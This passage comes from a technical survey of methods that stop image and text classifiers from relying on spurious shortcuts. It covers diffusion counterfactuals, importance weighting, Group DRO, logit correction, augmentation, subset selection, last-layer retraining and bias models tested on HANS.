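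As with filtered data, the amplifier can still learn something about birds from perfectly aligned images. It may also misclassify real aligned photographs because they look different from the small generated images. Recipe I would then mark some of these photographs as exceptions.

The method also depends on the generator learning the shortcut, which Ciranni and colleagues call a hypothesis in their conference talk. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* found that whether a generator does so can depend on how long it trains. At certain stages of training, diffusion models produced new combinations of features that were correlated in their training data. The paper uses these images for the opposite purpose, to train a set of classifiers that disagree with one another and so rely on different cues.

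### How sampler settings change the bias

A generator's level of bias can vary even after training is complete. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models unchanged and varied only the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image. Two of these researchers also co-wrote *Diffusing DeBias*. The team compared the share of aligned images that a model generates, ρ_model, with the share in its training data, ρ_dataset. The bias is amplified if ρ_model is higher than ρ_dataset and reduced if it is lower.

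Stronger guidance increased the share of aligned images. On a two-class set of digits with coloured backgrounds, the same model produced a smaller share of aligned images than its training data contained at low guidance with few steps, and a larger share at high guidance. Taking more steps also made a difference when Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters, while a score for image quality soon stopped improving.

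The lawyer experiment shows that the sampler changes the bias. Roos and colleagues didn't measure how often lawyers in the training data are men, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model amplifies the bias in that data. They cite Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, who attribute much of Stable Diffusion's apparent gender amplification to a mismatch between the detailed captions used in training and the short prompts used in tests.

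Adding more fresh random noise during generation generally led to more aligned images, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more of the rare combinations. They reason that most paths from noise to a finished image lead to an aligned one, so a random jump between paths is more likely to end on an aligned path than to leave one. With few steps, however, numerical errors may push images away from the common combinations. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added noise, but in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without it.

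The timing of the noise fits the earlier calculation about guidance. On the coloured digits, noise mattered only at intermediate levels, between about 5 and 40 on a scale that starts at 80. In Roos and colleagues' examples, the final background colour was guessable from a level of about 15, before the digit had taken shape. The generator thus determines the spurious attribute first, at least on this simple dataset.

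Strong guidance can also remove a shortcut. In a ten-class version, each digit has its own background colour, and the colour for nine is grey. At *w* = 12, the model never generated grey backgrounds for nines, because grey lies in the middle of the colour range and guidance pushes images away from the dataset average towards more extreme colours. An amplifier trained on these images would not learn that grey indicates a nine.

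DDB uses all 1,000 sampling steps, which is the safer choice for building an amplifier. A faster sampler with a few dozen steps could produce images that follow the shortcut less consistently than the real ones. The change would be hard to notice, because checking the generated images for a bias requires knowing what the bias is.

### Generating the exceptions instead

DiffuBias uses generated images for the opposite purpose, to supply the missing exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method, which uses existing models instead of training a new generator.

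1. Train an amplifier on the real images with generalised cross-entropy.
2. Select the 100 training images with the highest loss as presumed exceptions.
3. Have an image-captioning model write three captions for each.
4. Discard captions that contain none of the most frequent relevant words, such as the class names.
5. Give the remaining captions to Stable Diffusion, and generate about as many images as there are aligned ones in the training set.
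6. Train the target model on the real and generated images together.

The amplifier trains on the exceptions here, so both interference and memorisation can spoil the selection. Always selecting 100 images also causes errors when exceptions are rare. BFFHQ has only 96 exceptions, so at least four of the selected images must be aligned. In the version of BAR that Lee and colleagues built with 14 exceptions, at least 86 would be aligned.

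Mistakes also affect the target model more directly in DiffuBias than in DDB, because DiffuBias trains the target model on the generated images, while DDB uses them to train only the amplifier. Ko and colleagues found generated faces that didn't match their age label, and attribute some of them to aligned images selected by mistake. The captions may be another cause. One caption that passed the filter describes a man in a hat without mentioning his age, so Stable Diffusion could make him young or old.

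The next table shows test accuracy at the smallest and largest shares of exceptions tested. AmpliBias is an earlier method that generates exceptions with another type of image generator.

| Dataset | Exceptions | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | AmpliBias | DiffuBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 55.6% | 66.5% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 82.9% | 78.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
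| BAR | 1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| BAR | 5% | 82.5% | 82.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 34.6% | 27.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 40.9% |

DiffuBias works well on faces but helps little on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The captions generated for such small images often omit blur or noise, so Stable Diffusion is not prompted to reproduce them. A caption-based method can correct only biases that the captions describe. Ko and colleagues expect similar difficulties with medical images, which are unlike the images the pretrained models handle well.

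They also report 94.3% on Dogs & Cats with 5% exceptions, but in their test of the caption filter they give 84.0% for the same method and setting, which is the figure for AmpliBias in the main results. Without the filter, many of the images generated for BAR showed a setting but nobody performing the action, and accuracy with 5% exceptions fell from 85.2% to 67.7%, well below that of ordinary training.

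On BFFHQ with 0.5% exceptions, DiffuBias reached 78.9%, compared with 74.7% on conflicting faces for DDB's Recipe I. The low baseline of 55.6% suggests that Ko and colleagues also tested only on conflicting faces, but the two papers' training set-ups differ. DiffuBias also has an advantage largely unrelated to finding exceptions, because Stable Diffusion has already learned what old women and young men look like from a vast collection of other pictures, whereas DDB trains its generator only on the biased dataset. This also makes DiffuBias quicker. It took three hours to generate its BFFHQ images on an A100, though that is a faster processor than the one used for DDB.

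Generators can also be used to balance the data. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tune diffusion models on the images of each group, sometimes with a separate model for each cluster within a group. They train a classifier first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. The results were comparable to Group DRO's, and better when the bias was more severe. This approach requires known groups, so if the shortcut is unknown, a method such as DDB would first have to find them.

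## Turning the amplifier's signal into a better classifier

Even with a perfect amplifier, the target model would have only 56 images of waterbirds on land to learn from in Waterbirds. The obvious response is to give these images more weight, and Just Train Twice does so by repeating each presumed exception 100 times on this dataset. The target model can then either learn to recognise waterbirds on land or memorise the 56 images. In both cases, its training loss on them falls to zero, after which the extra weight has little further effect.

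### Why extra weight wears off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the heavier class. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on how many test images the networks called dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on about 82% of test images, while networks with the same weights but different random starts agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which makes agreement somewhat easier.)

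The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains this. Let a sample's margin *m* be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the other. Once *m* is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight *w* has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore requires an extra margin of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which is nearly half of a margin of 10 but less than 5% of a margin of 100. A network that fits all its training data can keep lowering its loss by enlarging every margin, so this fixed extra matters less and less. A linear classifier ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest samples on each side. That boundary depends on where the samples lie, so repeating a sample doesn't move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this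 effect formally.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to methods that change the sample weights during training, including Group DRO. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than samples. Each update adds a multiple of each training input to the model's parameters. The sample weights change these multiples, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination fits every label exactly. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same model as ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks if the sample weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small.

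The weights matter again if the model can't fit every training sample, because they then affect which samples it gets wrong. Stopping training early can prevent a complete fit, and so can a strong penalty on large parameters. Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty makes little difference if it is too weak to significantly lower training performance. Sagawa and colleagues tested both remedies, with a penalty 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

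| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Both remedies help Group DRO and harm ordinary training. A model trained the ordinary way that can't fit every example fails on the exceptions, because they contribute little to the average loss. Regularisation alone therefore doesn't fix a shortcut, and weighting examples without regularisation may not fix it either.

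The Waterbirds result in the first row doesn't quite fit the theory. Group DRO fitted every training image, yet it beat ordinary training by 17 points. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, may be part of the reason. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs in networks with batch normalisation, and that the effect disappeared when they removed it. But the CelebA network also uses batch normalisation, and Group DRO gained nothing there.

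Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, didn't restore the effect of the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. They suggest this is because dropout doesn't penalise the large parameters that produce large margins. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect, whereas fine-tuning usually takes three or four. Many debiasing experiments may therefore stop early enough for weighting to work.

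### Fixed weights or pseudo-groups

With a fixed weight, someone has to choose how much an exception should count. Group DRO avoids this choice by treating the marked and unmarked samples of each class as separate groups and adjusting the group weights during training. After each step, it multiplies the weight of group *k* by $e^{\nu L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the group's loss and ν controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If one group's loss stays at 2.0 and another's at 0.1, then with ν = 0.01 the first group's weight grows 6.7-fold relative to the second's in 100 steps.

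Memorisation interferes here because once the network has fitted both groups, their losses are almost equal and the weights stop moving, even if the network still does badly on new images from one group. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. This adds about eight times as much for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps emphasising the small group after its training loss has fallen.

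Pseudo-groups can also lead Group DRO to emphasise mislabelled images. If an amplifier marks mainly such images, their group's loss stays high until the network memorises them, and Group DRO keeps increasing the group's weight in the meantime. A fixed weight limits how much these images can distort training.

### Adding the amplifier's prediction to the target model's

Logit correction changes what the target model has to learn from each sample. Logits are a network's raw output scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. During training, logit correction adds the logarithm of the amplifier's probabilities to the target model's logits *f*:

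$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(f + \log p_{\mathrm{bias}}), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_{\mathrm{bias},k}\,e^{f_k}}{\sum_j p_{\mathrm{bias},j}\,e^{f_j}}.$$

The loss is the cross-entropy of *q*, and the amplifier stays fixed while the target model learns. At test time, the target model uses *f* alone. This approach is also called a product of experts because *q* is the product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

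For a sample with label *y*, the loss is

$$-\log q_y = -f_y - \log p_{\mathrm{bias},y} + \log \sum_j p_{\mathrm{bias},j}\,e^{f_j},$$

and its gradient with respect to the target model's logits is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q_y)}{\partial f_k} = q_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y].$$

The gradient for the correct class therefore has size 1 − $q_y$. An aligned image that the amplifier classifies correctly has a small gradient from the start. In the next table, there are two classes, and the amplifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on an aligned image and 0.05 on an exception.

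| Size of the gradient | Aligned image | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained target model, ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Untrained target model, logit correction | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Target model 90% sure of the right answer, ordinary loss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Target model 90% sure of the right answer, logit correction | 0.006 | 0.68 |

Suppose that 95 of every 100 samples are aligned. With the ordinary loss, the aligned samples initially push the network towards the shortcut with a force of 47.5, and the 5 exceptions push back with 2.5. With logit correction, the two forces are 95 × 0.05 and 5 × 0.95, which both equal 4.75. They cancel, so there is initially no net push towards the shortcut, while all 100 samples still push the network towards the core attribute.

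A weight of 19 on each exception would also balance the forces at the start, but the two methods diverge as the target model improves. In the last row of the table, the exception's gradient is 117 times as large as the aligned image's, and the forces are no longer balanced. The exceptions now push the model to treat a water background as evidence for a landbird, so the correction can go too far.

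### Calibrated held-out predictions

Logit correction has a probabilistic justification. Let *c* be the bird's appearance and *a* the background, and assume that within each class the two are independent. Then

$$p(y\mid c,a) \propto p(c\mid y)\,p(y\mid a).$$

If $p_{\mathrm{bias}}$ equals $p(y\mid a)$, the target model only has to learn $p(c\mid y)$, which depends on the bird alone. The amplifier's output must therefore accurately reflect how well the background predicts the label. An overconfident amplifier makes the correction too large, and one that has memorised the exceptions to this pattern gives them no correction.

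Memorisation-aware training (MAT), from Bayat and colleagues, addresses both problems. It counters memorisation by using held-out predictions from XRM's twin networks. It then calibrates these predictions by replacing the twins' confidence with the frequency of each true label among the images that the twins assign to a given class.

Suppose the held-out predictions follow the background perfectly. The twins then predict "landbird" for 3,554 Waterbirds training images, of which 56 show waterbirds. The calibrated probability of a waterbird for these images is 56/3,554, or 1.6%, however confident the twins are. For images on water, the calibrated probability of a landbird is 184/1,241, or 14.8%. A waterbird on land therefore gets a larger correction than a landbird on water. This is appropriate because waterbirds make up a smaller share of the land images than landbirds do of the water images.

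Bayat and colleagues compared MAT with Group DRO on groups from XRM. Both methods use the same twins, so differences in accuracy come mainly from how they use the twins' signal. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three methods had no group labels for training or validation, and the last column shows MAT with group labels for validation only.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO | MAT | MAT, labelled validation |
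|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 72.2% | 68.1% | 74.0% |

The two methods are within a point of each other on three datasets, but MAT is four points worse on CivilComments. MAT's main advantage is convenience, since it doesn't divide the training data into groups. Its result on CivilComments depends heavily on the settings and on when training stops. An earlier method called Logit Correction takes its amplifier from Learning from Failure and also mixes images from different groups. With labelled validation data, it reached 90.5% on Waterbirds, higher than MAT, but 88.1% on CelebA and 70.3% on CivilComments.

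Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting logits is more robust than weighting because it changes the classifier that training converges to. They demonstrate this with logistic regression on 100 points in two dimensions, but their shift grows with the size of the model's parameters, while MAT's stays fixed. Kini, Oymak and colleagues prove in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) that for a linear model that can separate the classes, fixed additive shifts by class lead to the same classifier as ordinary training, as weights do. This is because a fixed shift eventually acts like a constant weight. In the earlier example, once the target model is very confident, the exception's gradient is about 19² = 361 times the aligned image's, so the correction acts like a weight of 361 from then on.

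Multiplying the logits does change the final classifier. Scaling down the logits of a rare class or group means that training requires a larger margin there, and this requirement grows along with the margins. Early in training, however, the same scaling shrinks the gradients of the rare samples, which hinders learning from them. Kini and colleagues therefore combine multiplication with additive shifts, which help early on. Their group version needs group labels, though pseudo-groups could replace them.

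These theorems describe the end of very long training. MAT stops when worst-group accuracy on the validation data no longer improves, so it may never reach that stage. On Waterbirds, it reduced the exceptions' self-influence scores more than Group DRO did, so it seems to have limited memorisation before training stopped.

### Making new exceptions by swapping and mixing

Weights and logit shifts reuse the same few exceptions. Augmentation methods make new ones from existing data, usually without the large generators that DiffuBias requires.

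The method that Lee, Kim and colleagues introduced with BFFHQ works on a network's internal features. It trains two encoders, one meant to capture the core attribute and the other the spurious attribute, using the losses and weights from Learning from Failure. It then randomly swaps the spurious features between images. If most zeros are red and most ones are green, combining the shape features of a red zero with the colour features of a green one produces the features of a green zero. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random swaps bring in colour features from a different class, so most swaps produce an exception even when the batch contains none. Swapping starts after an initial period of training because the encoders first have to learn to separate shape from colour, which they can only learn from real exceptions.

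*BiaSwap* swaps spurious features in the images themselves. An amplifier sorts the training images into aligned images and presumed exceptions. An image-translation network then gives an aligned image the spurious appearance of a presumed exception while trying to preserve the aligned image's content. If the network also changes the core attribute, the new image has the wrong label.

Other methods blend whole images, based on a technique called mixup:

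$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

SelecMix blends pairs of images that contradict the shortcut. Either the two images share a label but the amplifier represents them differently, or they have different labels but the amplifier represents them similarly. Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land gives an image whose label is clear but whose background supports neither class. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, which makes 59,192 such pairs. Memorising them all would be harder for a network than memorising 56 fixed photographs, although every pair still includes one of the same 56 birds.

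Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, learn the mixing proportions instead of drawing them at random. Their method blends images presumed to be bias-aligned with presumed exceptions. It adjusts the proportions to make the blends hard for the current classifier, while the classifier learns to classify them correctly. They report better results than earlier methods on Corrupted CIFAR-10, Waterbirds, CelebA and BAR, and a benefit even on data without an apparent bias.

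Morerio and colleagues find the exceptions by either stopping an ordinary network at a chosen training accuracy or using its predictions from every epoch. A target accuracy is easier to transfer to a new dataset than the number of epochs that Just Train Twice has to tune. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation between being misclassified and being an exception was about 0.6 when training accuracy reached 75%. A quarter of the images are misclassified at that accuracy, so a correlation of 0.6 requires at least 11% of the images to be exceptions. If only 5% were exceptions, the correlation could not exceed 0.4 at the same accuracy, so the method would need a higher target on more strongly biased data.

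### Selecting a small training set

Removing data can work when weighting doesn't. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, leaving out part of a class changed the network's predictions even after long training, and weighting couldn't undo the change. Sagawa and colleagues used this effect to reduce reliance on a shortcut by discarding aligned images, but they needed group labels to choose which ones. Fazla and Hashemi choose the images without group labels by scoring the difficulty of the spurious and core features separately.

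1. Train an amplifier. After each epoch, give every image the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so that images the amplifier already fits count for more.
2. Freeze the amplifier and train a second network with logit correction.
3. Average each image's loss over all epochs, separately for the two networks. The amplifier's average measures the difficulty of the spurious feature, and the second network's average measures that of the core feature.
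4. Cluster the images by their loss histories under the amplifier. The cluster with high losses contains the presumed exceptions.
5. Fill the new training set with presumed exceptions. If there is room left, add aligned images from the whole range of core difficulty.
6. Train an ordinary network on this set, with weights that balance the classes.

In step 1, an image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007. Images that the amplifier predicts badly therefore have almost no effect on its training, much as in Echoes. Step 5 applies to small training sets. For larger ones, the method instead adds the aligned images with the easiest core features, because a network is more likely to rely on the background when the bird is hard to recognize and the background is easy.

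The table shows worst-group accuracy with 10% of the training data. MetaShift is another set of photographs, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars. The group-balanced selection uses true group labels.

| Dataset | All data, classes balanced | Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | Random 10% | Group-balanced 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 83.4% | 1.8% | 71.7% |
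| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 51.1% | 84.0% |

The gain on Waterbirds is 10.8 points by these figures, but 11.33 in the paper's introduction and 10.44 in its main text. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Ten per cent happens to suit Waterbirds very well, because it amounts to 479 images, so a set that includes all 240 exceptions is half exceptions and half aligned images. Simpler selections also do well there. Choosing the 10% of images with the highest EL2N score, a common measure of how large a network's errors are, gave 88.1%. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, the same rule gave only 35.2% and 28.5%, far below ordinary training, so the separate scores matter much more on those datasets.

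Fazla and Hashemi also check whether the second network's score measures how hard the bird itself is to classify. For the 100 images with the highest scores, they compare the scores with those of a network trained on birds without backgrounds, and report a cosine similarity of 0.918. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because losses are never negative, and lists of non-negative numbers tend to have high cosine similarity. Even two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

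The method saves time only when someone reuses the selected set. Finding it requires training two networks on all the data.

### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods assume the target model has to learn the core attribute from the exceptions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary networks have often learned it already. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of aligned images, then tested them on ordinary test images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

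| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% aligned | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% aligned | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% aligned | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw an exception recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had learned what the birds look like, but the original backgrounds influenced its predictions more. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

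The last row suggests that not every error on Waterbirds comes from the shortcut. A network trained only on birds against grey could not have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from this dataset, yet it did little better on the worst group than the network trained on 95% aligned images. Its errors may instead have come from unfamiliar backgrounds.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps everything the network has learned except its last layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and trains a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are close to those of Group DRO, or slightly better, except on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7%. But DFR uses the group labels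 of the validation set for training, so it isn't an unsupervised method.

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) holds back some of the training images and retrains the network's last layer on them, giving more weight to those that the original network predicts poorly. The original network thus serves as its own amplifier, and its predictions are for images it wasn't trained on. In Bayat and colleagues' comparison, AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, using group labels only for validation.

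Holding images back is important for last-layer retraining in general. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining on images the network has already seen works significantly worse. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) gives a likely reason. In a two-dimensional plot of a ResNet-50's features on Waterbirds, the exceptions appeared better separated from the aligned images if the network hadn't trained on them. A new last layer can also use features that the network memorised if it is retrained on the same images. Nguyen and colleagues train the network on one part of the data, then train only the last layer with Group DRO on another part that has group labels. With Group DRO on the whole network, validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs, although training accuracy stayed near 100%.

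### How much correction a network needs

If the network has already learned the core features, retraining only its last layer can be enough to correct it. In a two-class ResNet-50, that layer has about 4,100 of the network's more than 20 million weights. Retraining it on exceptions to the shortcut only adjusts how much the classifier relies on each existing feature, which takes far fewer images than learning to recognise a bird.

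However, the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may account for much of their ability to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The spurious attribute was a simple digit on top, and the core attribute below it was a harder digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A new last layer still recovered the harder digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. When the top digit didn't match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three.

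This is consistent with the findings of Shah and colleagues, who measured which features a network's predictions depend on, because a network can represent a feature but hardly use it. But if the core attribute is much harder to learn than the spurious one and no training examples break the correlation between them, the network may represent the core attribute too poorly for a new last layer to use it.

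Last-layer retraining can also leave much of a bias in place. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, a ResNet-50 followed the shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from tests on medical data that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

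Held-out exceptions are also scarce without a balanced validation set. Setting aside a fifth of the Waterbirds training images to train the last layer would provide only about 11 waterbirds on land and leave 45 for training the rest of the network.

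## Bias models for text and language models

Language researchers also train a second model to capture a shortcut, but they usually make it weak instead of amplifying its bias. By 2019, several groups were building such bias models by hand for shortcuts they already knew about. In MultiNLI, for example, a classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair can't check whether that sentence follows from the first, so it has to rely on cues such as negation words. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) trained such a classifier in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, and it reached 54% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing.

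That paper and two others from 2020 looked for ways to obtain a bias model without knowing the shortcut. All three tested their methods on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

### The HANS challenge set

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to test for three related shortcuts. Each leads a model to answer "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The table shows sentence pairs for which this answer is wrong.

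| The model answers "entailment" if the second sentence is | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

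HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The second sentence follows from the first in half of them, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment", but their accuracy was below 10% in most of the categories where it was not. BERT misclassified every pair whose sentences differed only in who did what to whom, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

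MultiNLI has few training examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. The shortcut gives the right label for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of the pairs it gets wrong, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a second shortcut based on negation, which leaves 128 pairs from which it could learn about word order.

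### A bias model that has seen little data

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, make the bias model weak by training it on very few examples. They first tested whether BERT learns shortcuts early by adding a digit to the second sentence in 30% of the MultiNLI pairs. The digit matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. Early in training, BERT classified almost every test pair with a matching digit correctly and almost every pair with a misleading digit incorrectly.

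Their method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of BERT on 2,000 random training pairs for three epochs.
2. Record its predictions on the remaining pairs.
3. Train the main model with a debiasing loss that uses these predictions, such as the product of experts described earlier.

MultiNLI has about 392,000 training pairs, so more than 99% of the predictions in step 2 are for pairs the bias model didn't train on, and it can't get the exceptions among them right by memorising them. Repeating the 2,000 pairs three times makes the bias model confident. After one epoch on 5,000 pairs, it gave most of its answers a probability of only about 40%, too low to produce much of a correction. Without using HANS, Utama and colleagues chose the number of pairs and epochs so that the bias model was right on 60% to 70% of unseen training pairs and at least 90% confident in more than nine predictions out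 of ten.

### A bias model that is small

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, use all the training data but a much smaller network. Their bias model, TinyBERT, has about 4 million parameters, and the main model, BERT, has 110 million. TinyBERT reaches 67% accuracy on MultiNLI, which is within the range that Utama and colleagues aim for. It makes its predictions on the same examples it was trained on, so the method depends on the network being too small, or trained too briefly, to memorise many exceptions to the shortcut.

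To see what TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 of its most confident training errors by hand. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. These two shortcuts, which earlier researchers had found manually, could therefore account for most of the errors.

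The table shows how HANS accuracy changed when Sanh and colleagues trained BERT in a product of experts with TinyBERT.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | HANS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

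Accuracy rose by 30 points (24 according to the paper's text) on the pairs that contradict the shortcut, but fell by 17 points on the others. Both changes are partly due to BERT answering "entailment" less often, for 62% of the HANS pairs instead of 86%. The average of the two accuracies rose by 6 points. It is a better measure of progress, because answering "entailment" less often raises it only if the model also distinguishes the two kinds of pair better.

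Clark and colleagues tried a similar two-step method with small models, but the main model always did poorly, sometimes not much better than chance. They believe the small models had learned much more than the bias, so the main model avoided valid ways of solving the task. They therefore train both models together, with an extra loss that encourages the small model to learn the simple patterns in place of the main model. At each step, the method also refits each model's last layer to predict the label without the other model. If both models use the same cue, their combined prediction counts it twice, and training pushes one of them to drop it.

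The next table compares the three approaches. The figures for Utama and colleagues are for their product of experts.

| Bias model | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after | HANS, before | HANS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs (Utama and colleagues) | 84.5% | 80.7% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | 84.5% | 81.4% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Small model trained jointly (Clark and colleagues) | 84.3% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 64.4% |

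The methods that gained most on HANS also lost most on ordinary data. Some loss is unavoidable because the shortcuts help on MultiNLI. But with a bias model built by hand for word overlap, the product of experts reached 67.9% on HANS, and its loss on MultiNLI was 2.2 points smaller than with the automatic bias model. The automatic model probably also steered the main model away from information needed for the task.

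Utama and colleagues reduce this loss by gradually weakening the correction during training. They raise the bias model's probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8, then rescale them to add up to 1. A prediction of 98% for one of three classes, with 1% for each of the others, becomes 95%. This raised accuracy on MultiNLI to 81.9% and lowered it on HANS to 66.8%. On a paraphrase task, letting the power fall to zero brought the shortcut back, so a network can still learn it late in training.

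### When weakness marks hard samples instead

A weak model is a useful stand-in for a biased one only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. Clark and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to hold. Some simple patterns are also valid. In answering questions about images, for example, a question that starts with "How many" calls for a number, whatever the image shows. A small model learns this rule, and debiasing may then steer the main model away from it. To address this, Clark and colleagues use the small model to rule out answers to which it assigns an extremely low probability, and the main model chooses among the rest.

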